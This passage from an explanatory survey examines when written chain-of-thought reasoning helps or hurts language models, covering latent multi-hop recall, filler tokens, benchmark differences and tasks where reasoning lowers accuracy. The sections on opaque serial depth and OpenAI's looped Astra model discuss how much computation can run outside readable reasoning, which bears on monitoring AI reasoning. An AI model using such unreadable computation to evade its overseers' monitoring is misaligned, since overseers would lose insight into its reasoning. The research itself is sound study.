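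Theorists count a problem as solved only if the model answers every input correctly, whereas a benchmark reports average accuracy. So a problem can be too hard for a fixed number of layers in the theorists' sense and still be easy in most cases. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a model without a chain of thought may score close to 100% on such a problem. They therefore study the task's ceiling, which is the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth could reach. Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 and similar benchmarks.

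Chen and colleagues' task is also more complicated than following a chain of facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports evidence that longer chains need more layers, but says it appears to be an open question whether the same kind of bound holds for these chains.

In practice, small models trained for a single task can work out more when they have more layers. He et al. trained transformers to combine a series of rotations, with 60 possible results, and measured how many they could combine without writing anything. Models with two layers managed about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. They could combine more rotations than they had layers, probably because a model can combine rotations in pairs and then combine the pairs.

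General-purpose models did far worse. The researchers described the same task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time when it used its full chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% for any number of rotations tested, and guessing would score 1.7%. A lack of layers can't explain this failure, since a two-layer model trained for the task could follow eight rotations. A general model has to read the rules from the prompt and apply them using what it learned in training.

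*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates the limit for real models by counting the basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that might have to happen one after another between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, with the longest prompt the model accepts, the count is at most 11,662. For the version with 1 billion parameters, it is at most 4,490, so the limit is only about 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times the parameters. But a calculation in a word problem can take thousands of these operations, so the figures don't show how many calculations a model can do in one pass.

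### Combining facts without writing them down

Many experiments on this use two-hop questions, in which the second lookup depends on the result of the first. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A right answer doesn't prove that it recalled both facts, because the combined fact may have appeared in its training data.

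Balesni, Korbak and Evans (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, they included the combined question and its answer in the training data so that the models could learn to combine facts, and they tested the models on the other 243. The models knew the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

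One possible cause is that a model stores the facts in the wrong order. If it retrieves the name of Russ's spouse, Hay, in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the name comes too late to be used to look up the birthplace. The researchers tested this by training facts about spouses into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and facts about birthplaces into higher ones. The model's accuracy when answering directly still didn't rise above chance.

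The models did better when they had seen both facts in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favorite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created those languages. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing any steps. It knew about 65% of the real facts when asked for them alone, so it seems to have combined the two facts about a third of the time when it knew both.

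Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent the name "Hay" differently when it is the answer to one question than when it is the subject of another. Writing the name down would solve this problem, because the model would then read it as ordinary text. They don't know why the task is easier when the second fact is real.

The ability also seems to come late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a person's birth year, which they could work out only through information about another person. Most models scored near chance. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

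Much larger models can do more. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions about well-known facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as ages at death, atomic numbers, award winners and the order in which US states joined the union. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, but in one condition the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens.

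| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong, which may have lowered its score. The model may also have sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, though this is unlikely.

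A question's difficulty depends on more than the number of hops. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the prompt several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all of the two- and three-hop questions and over 75% of the four-hop ones correctly. It could follow the chain, so much of the difficulty with the original questions must lie in recalling the facts at the right point in the forward pass. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions also rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts.

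GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can work out still more before it writes anything. One question starts from the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. The model has to count the letters in his surname and then name the element with that atomic number. Describing Belgrade instead of naming it adds further steps. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both had to answer immediately.

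| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each model answered each version 20 or 50 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. These examples are among the most revealing of 24 handwritten questions, so the percentages don't apply to such questions in general. Astra may also have found some answers without doing every step. Still, it often succeeded on questions that required four or five steps, while the models Greenblatt tested failed at four hops.

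### Tokens without content

Filler tokens nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions, although counting to 300 gives no information about state mottos or Nobel Prize winners. Greenblatt saw a smaller effect on 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems:

| What Claude Opus 4.5 received before answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 45% |
| The problem and a count to 300 | 51% |
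| The problem and a row of dots | 50% |
| The problem and 300 words of dummy Latin text | 51% |
| The problem five times | 51% |

The filler tokens themselves seem to matter, because changing the prompt's explanation of what they were for made almost no difference. This makes it less likely that the unusual prompt works only as a cue to try harder.

The model processes every filler token through all its layers, which lets it do more work at once, such as looking up several facts or trying the same calculation in more than one place. But the filler is fixed in advance, so the model can't use it to carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. As He and colleagues put it, filler adds width and not depth. Filler can still help with a multi-step problem if the model wasn't making full use of its depth without it.

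Models can therefore compute without writing meaningful text, but so far this replaces only a small part of written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same mathematics problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, a gain of about 46 points, compared with 6 from filler. The ability to use filler is fairly new. In 2022, a row of dots did not help LaMDA, and Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, is the earliest model for which Greenblatt measured a benefit from repeating the problem.

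### Training a model to leave out the steps

A model can also learn to leave out steps it once wrote. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained models on arithmetic with the steps written out, then gradually removed steps from the training examples. After each removal, the models had to do a little more of the calculation internally. Balesni and colleagues describe this as a particularly successful example of its kind, with only a small fraction of the original steps left at the end.

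The method changes how a model uses its layers but doesn't add any. He and colleagues note that a model trained this way still answers in one pass, so it has the same limit on how much it can work out as a model never trained on any steps. If a task needs more sequential steps as its inputs grow, training can't fit the reasoning for long inputs into a few tokens.

Arithmetic may suit this method better than most subjects. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model can do some arithmetic steps in parallel (such as the two car counts in the ferry problem), but not the steps in their two-hop questions. Success at internalizing arithmetic therefore doesn't show that a model could internalize an equally long chain of facts.

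### Using the same layers more than once

A developer can give a model more depth without adding parameters by running some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token. This is called recurrent depth, and a model built this way is a looped transformer. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model and takes about as much computation, but it stores parameters for only 22 layers.

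Looping may help some tasks more than others. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters that can loop a variable number of times. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday situation, its accuracy largely leveled off after about eight loops. On GSM8K, its accuracy kept improving with more loops. This fits the idea that arithmetic needs more serial depth than everyday knowledge does. But Huginn can also write a chain of thought, so the result doesn't show how much written reasoning the loops could replace.

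In another design, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, instead of a written token. Each repetition adds a full pass through the layers, and the state can carry far more information than a single word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that, if people can't interpret these internal states, this design greatly increases how much serial work a model can do without readable steps.

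Astra's architecture became the subject of a public dispute shortly before the model's release. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model, a detail first reported by the technology publication The Information. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited looping so that the model's reasoning would stay readable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" in its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That could describe either a model that runs GPT-4's number of layers twice or one with up to twice as many ordinary layers.

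Astra seems able to do more than twice as much calculation without writing as earlier models. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, gave OpenAI models short programs that repeatedly update a few variables and asked for a final value without written reasoning. Baert estimated how many steps a program could have before a model got half the answers wrong. Astra could handle about 4 times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 times as many as GPT-4. Astra could predict some results without doing every step, so Baert also wrote versions that block the most obvious shortcuts. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

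Baert suggests one way looping could produce such a jump. Models store some of their internal results for each token so that later tokens can use them. If an early loop for a new token can use results from a late loop for an earlier token, the model can continue its work from token to token without writing it out. The depth of the computation could then grow with the length of the text, even if each token goes through only a few loops. But OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra stores its results this way.

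Nobody has shown that reusing layers caused Astra's gains. They could also have come from better training, better recall of facts or a larger model, and Astra probably differs from Sol in all three. To find out, researchers would need to compare two versions of the model that differ only in whether they reuse layers.

The number of steps that a model can do in one pass has grown a great deal in a few years. GPT-4 answered about a tenth of Greenblatt's two-hop questions directly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half. Qwen4-Max needs written steps for few GSM8K problems, while Qwen3-8B needs them for most. Whether a question needs written steps therefore depends on the model, and any list of such questions will need new tests when a new model comes out.

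Larger models don't necessarily have fewer problems that they can solve only with a chain of thought. He et al. tested four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, with and without a chain of thought. Without one, the largest model solved the most problems, 33%, while the lowest score was 13%. But the chain of thought raised all four models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points, because the larger models also solved more problems with it.

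## Why many commonsense questions can be answered directly

One CommonsenseQA question asks how a car might get off a freeway. The right option is "exit ramp", and the wrong ones include "driveway". A model could write that freeways have exits only at certain points, that a ramp connects each exit to other roads, and that a driveway leads to a house. But, as with the wet coat, none of these sentences produces a result that the next one needs, and together they add little to the answer. Texts about freeways mention exit ramps so often that a model can give this option a high probability in its first forward pass.

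A StrategyQA question asks whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery. Geva and colleagues break it into four steps:

1. Find out what kind of battery a Prius has.
2. Find out what that kind of battery is made of.
3. Find the melting point of that material.
4. Decide whether a microwave can get that hot.

Each step needs the result of the one before, so the serial depth is four, as in the baker's problem. But the first three steps only look up existing facts, and the last compares two temperatures. A model that has learned a lot about batteries may even skip a step, for example by going straight from the type of battery to its melting point. The baker's 168, 150 and 25 are specific to that problem, so a model can't look them up.

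People seem to find combining the facts easy too. Geva and colleagues answered 100 StrategyQA questions themselves, using Wikipedia, and got 13 wrong. They attributed 10 of these errors to trouble finding evidence, 3 to ambiguous questions, and none to combining the facts. A small model they trained scored 63.6% when given only the question. Adding the right Wikipedia paragraphs raised its score by about 7 points, to 70.7%. Having a second model answer the earlier steps first, so that only the last step remained, added about 1 more point, for a score of 72.0%. The model was weak by today's standards, so these figures are only a rough guide.

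This helps explain why most 2024 models gained a few points on StrategyQA and almost none gained on CommonsenseQA. Writing down one fact can help a model recall the next, but there is little to calculate afterwards. Sprague and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that CommonsenseQA questions can hardly be turned into a plan a model could carry out.

Unlike CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA also used models to filter out easy questions. Five models tried to answer each new question, and Geva and colleagues rejected it if at least four succeeded. They also rejected it if three other models, which they kept retraining as the dataset grew, all answered it correctly. In total they rejected 3,305 questions and kept 2,780. This must have removed many questions that a model could answer by association.

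Even so, some CommonsenseQA questions need more than an association. Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 questions from the dataset by what made them easy or hard for BERT-Large, the best model they tested in 2018. A question could fall into more than one category.

| Feature of the question | Share of questions | Accuracy of BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| A surface clue points to the right answer | 35% | 77.7% |
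| It involves negation or opposites | 7% | 42.8% |
| It needs a specific fact | 13% | 38.4% |
| The right answer is more specific than a wrong one | 31% | 35.4% |
| The answer must meet several conditions | 23% | 23.8% |

An example of the last kind asks what you can do on a hot day to enjoy something cool and sweet. "Eat ice cream" meets both conditions, while "fresh cake" is only sweet. Checking each option against both conditions is a short procedure, so written steps should help with questions like this if they help anywhere in CommonsenseQA.

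### Things that rarely appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer an explanation of when an association is enough. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's country pages name the capital and its city pages describe the climate, but a country page usually doesn't describe its capital's climate. A model trained on these pages has rarely seen "France" next to the climate of Paris, so it should do better if it writes "Paris" first. They call such training data local, because each document covers a few closely related things. They argue that written steps help when two things rarely appear together but something else connects them.

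In the simplest case, A influences B and B influences C. The probability of C given A is then a sum over the possible values of B:

> P(C given A) = sum over B of P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Suppose that each variable is 0 or 1, equally often, and matches its neighbor 80% of the time. If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model trained on A with B and B with C can calculate this by going through B. If it was never trained on A with C and has to answer directly, it will probably use how often C is 1 overall, which is 0.5. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, going through the intermediate variables always gives a less biased estimate than answering directly for a model trained only on neighboring pairs.

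They then tested this on small transformers. They built ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and 100 random links through which one variable influenced another. Each training text listed the values of some of the variables. For each network, the researchers chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never showed both members of a pair in the same text. After training, the model had to estimate the probability of one variable's value given the other's.

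There were five training conditions. In two, each text covered a variable and its neighbors, and the two differed only in how the researchers sampled the neighborhood's size. Another two used clusters from a different network, so variables that appeared together usually had little influence on each other. In the fifth, each text listed nearly all the variables.

Intermediate steps clearly beat direct estimates only in the first two conditions. They worked about equally well whether the researchers or the model chose the intermediate variables, but going through irrelevant variables didn't help. When the clusters were wrong, the model never learned reliable links to chain together. Steps made no substantial difference when each text included nearly all the variables. The model's direct estimates were almost perfect when two related variables had appeared together in the local texts.

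These results average the estimates from ten chains, but with only one or two chains, the estimates were worse than direct ones. In the 80% example, for instance, a single chain gives 0.8 when it draws B = 1 and 0.2 when it draws B = 0, so its average squared error is 0.058, compared with 0.032 for always answering 0.5. Averaging ten chains reduces the error to 0.006. An ordinary chain of thought is a single chain, but the penalty may be smaller on a benchmark that checks only the final choice. A model that always took the more likely step would go from A = 1 to B = 1 to C = 1, and C = 1 is the best guess.

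The river question in CommonsenseQA shows how the idea might apply to everyday knowledge. The task is to say where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain. Few texts are likely to mention both upright cups and waterfalls. But an upright cup catches water that falls from above, and on a sunny day that can't be rain, so falling water connects the cup to the waterfall. Written steps could therefore help here, though they should not help with the freeway question. However, "river", "water" and "waterfall" appear together so often that a model might choose the waterfall without using the detail about the cup.

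The same idea fits arithmetic. Many texts state that 14 × 12 = 168, but probably none connects the baker's 14 trays directly to $75. To test the idea properly on commonsense questions, researchers would need to count how often each question's key terms appear together in a model's training data, and check whether step-by-step reasoning helps more when they rarely do. Prystawski and colleagues used only artificial variables, so we can't tell from their results how many CommonsenseQA questions are like the river one.

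### Steps that share a rule

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) focus on whether the steps of a problem resemble each other. They describe reasoning as a Markov chain, a series of states in which each state depends only on the one before it. A state is an intermediate result, such as the 150 rolls the baker has left. A transition is the rule that leads from one state to the next, and it may involve chance.

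The theory concerns how many worked examples a model needs in its prompt before it can pick the most likely final state. The examples show only the start and the end for direct answers, and also every state in between for a chain of thought. The idealized model counts what follows each state in the examples and chooses the most frequent continuation.

If every step uses the same rule, an example with T steps shows that rule T times, so the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. This advantage disappears if every step uses a different rule, because each example then shows each rule only once.

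Chance also affects how many examples are needed. The number grows with 1 / margin², where the margin is the probability of the most likely outcome minus that of the runner-up. In the 80% example, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for one step but 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 for both together, so learning the overall relationship from start and end points takes about 2.8 times as many examples as learning a single step. Written steps can therefore help even when the rules differ. But for one pair of rules that Wang and colleagues describe, the smallest margin is 0.2 for the single steps and 0.28 overall, so direct answers could need fewer examples.

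They tested the theory on DeepSeek-Math-7B with two-step problems, using rules such as "add 1 with a probability of 80%, otherwise subtract 2". The prompt contained between 8 and 60 examples. Written steps helped more when both steps of a problem used the same rule than when the rules differed, and in the different-rule condition they gave no benefit with some numbers of examples. They also helped more when the rules were more random. A weakness of the test is that, in the different-rule condition, the same letter could stand for one rule in the first step and another in the second, which might confuse a model for reasons outside the theory.

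Two tests with more realistic tasks gave similar results. In one, the model added either the same number or different numbers at each step. In the other, Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which city is the third largest in the second-largest state. Written steps helped more when both rankings used the same measure, either population or area, than when they used different ones.

When a question's steps are all different, the theory predicts a gain only if each step is clearer than the whole question. Each step of the Prius question needs different knowledge, and a gain of a few points on StrategyQA would fit this prediction. But the baker problem requires multiplication, subtraction, division and another multiplication, and problems like it gain the most. Shared rules can't explain that unless all arithmetic counts as one rule, and the theory doesn't define how broad a rule can be. It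 also describes models that learn the rules from examples in the prompt, whereas a language model can already multiply. Sprague and colleagues found that worked examples made little difference to which tasks gained. The theory is probably more useful for choosing examples than for predicting which commonsense questions need written steps.

### Other possible reasons for a gain near zero

The gain on CommonsenseQA could also be close to zero for reasons unrelated to how its questions work.

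| Possible reason | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Direct answers are already close to the highest possible score | Check whether weaker models gain more |
| Models have memorized the answers | Compare the gain on questions inside and outside the training data |
| The options give away the answer | Show a model the options without the question |
| Some official answers are doubtful | Compare the gain on doubtful and clear questions |
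| Steps fix some answers and spoil others | Count the answers that change in each direction |

The first test uses the results for individual models in the study by Sprague and colleagues. The figures give accuracy with direct answers first, then with a chain of thought.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.0 → 68.0 (0.0) | 55.8 → 66.1 (+10.3) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 79.0 → 78.5 (−0.5) | 54.8 → 63.2 (+8.4) |
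| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.0 → 80.6 (+1.6) | 65.0 → 73.4 (+8.4) |
| Qwen 2 72B | 87.3 → 87.4 (+0.1) | 76.9 → 81.7 (+4.8) |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 86.5 (−0.8) | 85.5 → 84.5 (−1.0) |

GPT-4o and Qwen 2 72B scored about as well as people do on CommonsenseQA, so they had almost no room to improve. Mistral 7B had about 20 points of room, but written steps didn't raise its score, although they did help it on StrategyQA. Llama 2 7B had even more room, and its score fell from 54.6% to 49.4% with written steps. High starting scores therefore can't fully explain why written steps often don't help on CommonsenseQA. They may matter for some models, though, since UL2 started with a much lower score in 2022 and did improve.

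Some commonsense benchmark questions have doubtful official answers. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from SIQA, which is about social situations. Five people rated how plausible each option was, without seeing the other options. In each dataset, the highest-rated option was not the official answer for 22.4% of the questions. One SIQA question asks how Ash will feel after making up for a failed test by retaking it. Raters gave "proud" 4.8 out of 5, but the official answer is one of the other two options, "relieved" and "accomplished".

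The doubtful questions aren't necessarily wrong. When people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the official answer more than 87% of the time. But both people and models did worse on these questions than on the rest. On CommonsenseQA, nine models averaged 63.4% on the doubtful questions and 82.8% on the others, while people scored 70.4% and 92.6%.

When a chain of thought leads to a sensible answer that isn't the official one, the answer counts as wrong. If written steps lowered a model's score by 10 points on the doubtful questions, that would cancel a gain of about 3 points on the others. Doubtful answers could hide a small gain this way, but not a 50-point gain like the one on GSM8K. Palta and colleagues didn't compare direct answers with a chain of thought, so the size of this effect is unknown.

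Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, looked for benchmark answers that models could have memorized. They searched the web for questions together with their answers, then checked whether the pages they found were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training data for language models. They found only 20 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA validation questions there (1.6%), compared with 28.7% of the ARC-Challenge test questions and 29.1% of those in MMLU. Even if a model had memorized all 20 answers and would otherwise have missed them, memorization would raise its direct score by only 1.6 points.

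The search covered pages up to October 2023 and couldn't detect private training data, so newer models may have seen more of the questions. Memorization is a more serious possibility for ARC, where Kurtulush also found little or no gain. Llama 2 70B scored about 11 points higher on the ARC questions found in Common Crawl than on the others, though those questions may be easier.

**Clues in the options.** Talmor and colleagues told question writers to avoid words closely tied to the answer, and most of the wrong options are closely related to the right one. This seems to have kept the crudest shortcuts from working well. A program that chose the option whose words were most similar to the question's scored between 22% and 29%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with random concepts, BERT-Large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. Simple associations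 are thus enough to rule out unrelated options but not closely related ones.

These results don't rule out subtler clues, though a clue isn't always a flaw. The freeway question, for example, is meant to test whether a model knows that cars leave freeways by exit ramps. It would be a flaw if a model could choose "exit ramp" without seeing the question, so the test in the table removes the question.

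**Gains and losses may cancel out.** Mistral 7B scored 68.0% both with and without written steps. The steps may have changed none of its answers, or they may have corrected as many as 32% of them and spoiled the same number. The overall scores can't show which is closer to the truth, but Sprague and colleagues have released all the models' replies, so anyone could count the changes. Sorting the changed answers by the features that Talmor and colleagues identified would also show whether questions with several conditions gain while the others lose. The average on MMLU hid a similar difference between questions with and without an equals sign.

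### Why "commonsense" is a poor guide

Sprague and colleagues classify both CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA as commonsense, yet Mistral 7B gained nothing from step-by-step reasoning on one and 10 points on the other. A model can answer a commonsense question about where to hang a wet coat with one letter, but other questions about everyday life need far more tracking than either dataset usually requires. If five friends hang their coats on numbered hooks and swap hooks several times, a model needs no special knowledge to work out whose coat is now on hook 3, but it has to update a list after every swap.

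It is therefore more useful to ask whether the answer is a familiar association, whether the necessary facts often appear together, and how many intermediate results the model must keep track of. These factors explain the differences between datasets better than the label "commonsense" does, but they don't yet reliably predict whether step-by-step reasoning will help on a single question.

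## When written reasoning adds errors, and when the answer depends on it

On some tasks, writing out steps causes more wrong answers than it corrects. These drops in score need checking, because the ones Kurtulush first found on MMLU and ARC came from a scoring error. Qwen2.5-7B's drop on HumanEval is still unexplained. The evidence is stronger when researchers have a reason to expect harm before running the test.

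### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Psychologists know of several tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) turned six of them into tests for the leading models of the time. Using a chain of thought clearly lowered the models' performance on three.

In the grammar task, a model sees 15 made-up words that follow hidden rules about which letters can come after which. It then has to say whether a new word follows them. Half of the new words do, and the others have one letter changed. People can often judge such words correctly without being able to state the rules.

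In the face task, a model sees a face and has to find the same person among five other pictures. The researchers generated the pictures so that everyone in them matches the same description, including age group, eye color and hair type. The remaining differences between the faces are hard to put into words.

In the vehicle task, a model sorts ten vehicles into two groups and learns after each guess whether it was right. It repeats the list until it gets all ten right in one pass or has made 15 passes. One feature gives the right group for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also has a unique license plate, so a model that looks up the plates in its earlier feedback can get all ten right on the second pass.

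The table shows results with direct answers, then with a chain of thought. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar task and 20% on the face task.

| Model | Grammar, accuracy | Faces, accuracy | Vehicles, passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
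| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 → 57.1 | not tested | not tested |

The vehicle task shows most clearly what went wrong. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it still got only about eight vehicles right after 15 passes, as many as it would have by using the unreliable feature alone. The harm disappeared when the researchers firmly told the models to match license plates. The written steps had led the models to look for a general rule when they only needed to look up each license plate.

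The paper's largest loss, 36.3 points, is less certain because it compares two different models. On 440 of the grammar problems, o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers. The sample also seems to have suited GPT-4o, which scored 87.5% with direct answers on all 4,400 problems. GPT-4o's own loss of 23 points when it reasoned step by step is better evidence.

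Unlike the baker's problem, which is a chain of calculations, these three tasks depend on information that is spread over many weak letter patterns, shown in a picture, or contained in a list of earlier answers. A few written sentences capture this information badly or draw attention away from it.

Models didn't share people's difficulty with the other three tasks. In one of them, people get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first explain how both could be true. On one set of such statements, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%, although Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored best without one, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original study had no training in logic, while models were trained on a great deal of text about it.

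Another task asks how much water a glass needs so that, when tilted, it spills at the same angle as a second glass. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. Models scored between 31% and 42% with or without written reasoning, with no significant differences, probably because they have no physical intuition for it to disrupt.

In the last task, people saw dozens of facts about four apartments, with each fact shown for a few seconds. Those who then deliberated chose worse than those who were distracted. Models could reread every fact in the prompt, and most chose better with step-by-step reasoning. When the best apartment stood out clearly, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell sharply, but it often gave no answer after reasoning.

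To check whether psychology helps predict where written reasoning hurts models, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the 378, and none had as large an average loss as their own results. Tasks that people overthink are therefore a good place to look for harm, although only three of the six tasks tested showed the predicted harm.

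Extended reasoning can also help or hurt on everyday questions. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that it helped models with questions about what a speaker really means, but hurt on some simple physics questions, where the intuitive answer was sometimes right.

### A reasoning mode that missed palindromes

Careful checking can hurt performance even on some tasks that seem to require it. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on operations with letters, which are hard for language models because a token usually covers several letters. One task was to say whether a string is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same forward and backward. Qwen3.6-27B did this task with its reasoning mode off and on, given zero, one or four examples.

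| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |

The published figures for four examples imply that the model got 55 of the 800 strings right only with reasoning off and 2 right only with it on. The losses came from rejecting real palindromes. The model recognized 91% of them with reasoning off and 77% with it on, and it almost never accepted a string that wasn't a palindrome. The software could read every answer, so formatting didn't cause the losses.

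Reasoning helped the model find palindromes when the prompt had no examples, so it isn't always harmful on this task. The examples seem to have changed how the model reasoned, but the study doesn't show how. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning text adds variation that can disrupt performance on a task the model already does well. The effect also depends on the model. Gemma 4 31B performed almost identically with and without reasoning on this and three other easy letter tasks.

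### Right answers lost along the way

A model can reach the right answer partway through its chain and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases, mainly in models that answer questions about images. They cut each chain at every line break and made the model answer at once. If the right answer appeared at any of these points but the full chain ended in a wrong one, they counted the extra reasoning as harmful.

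On one multiple-choice benchmark, a model called MM-Eureka scored 75.8% with no reasoning and 76.4% with a full chain. This 0.6-point gain understates the effect of the reasoning, because on 9.6% of the questions the model had the right answer at some point and ended with a wrong one.

This overstates how often reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one, because an unsure model made to answer at 20 different points will probably pick the right option once by luck. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because the rate was higher on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. But the open questions may have been harder. The researchers also sorted 4,842 of the harmful chains by cause and found that most involved faulty logic or a misreading of the image, while few involved arithmetic.

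### A higher average with less consistency

Most benchmark scores come from one reply per question, but a model can reply differently each time. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and asked each one 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation, one told it to think step by step, and one added no instruction.

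The researchers averaged accuracy over all the replies. They also counted how many questions a model got right in all 25 runs, in at least 90% of runs, and in at least 51%. The count for all 25 runs matters most to someone who needs an answer that never varies.

For the five models without a built-in reasoning mode, asking for step-by-step reasoning generally raised average accuracy compared with the direct prompt. The gain was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. The share of questions answered correctly in all 25 runs rose only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10.1 points. It didn't change significantly for GPT-4o, and it fell for the other three, with the largest drop, 17.2 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

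An invented example with five questions shows how the average can rise while perfect results become rarer:

| Question | Right out of 25, direct answer | Right out of 25, with steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 |
| B | 25 | 23 |
| C | 5 | 15 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 2 |
| Average accuracy | 44% | 60% |
| Right every time | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The steps help a lot on C and D, so the average rises by 16 points. But the model now fails twice on B, which it always got right without the steps.

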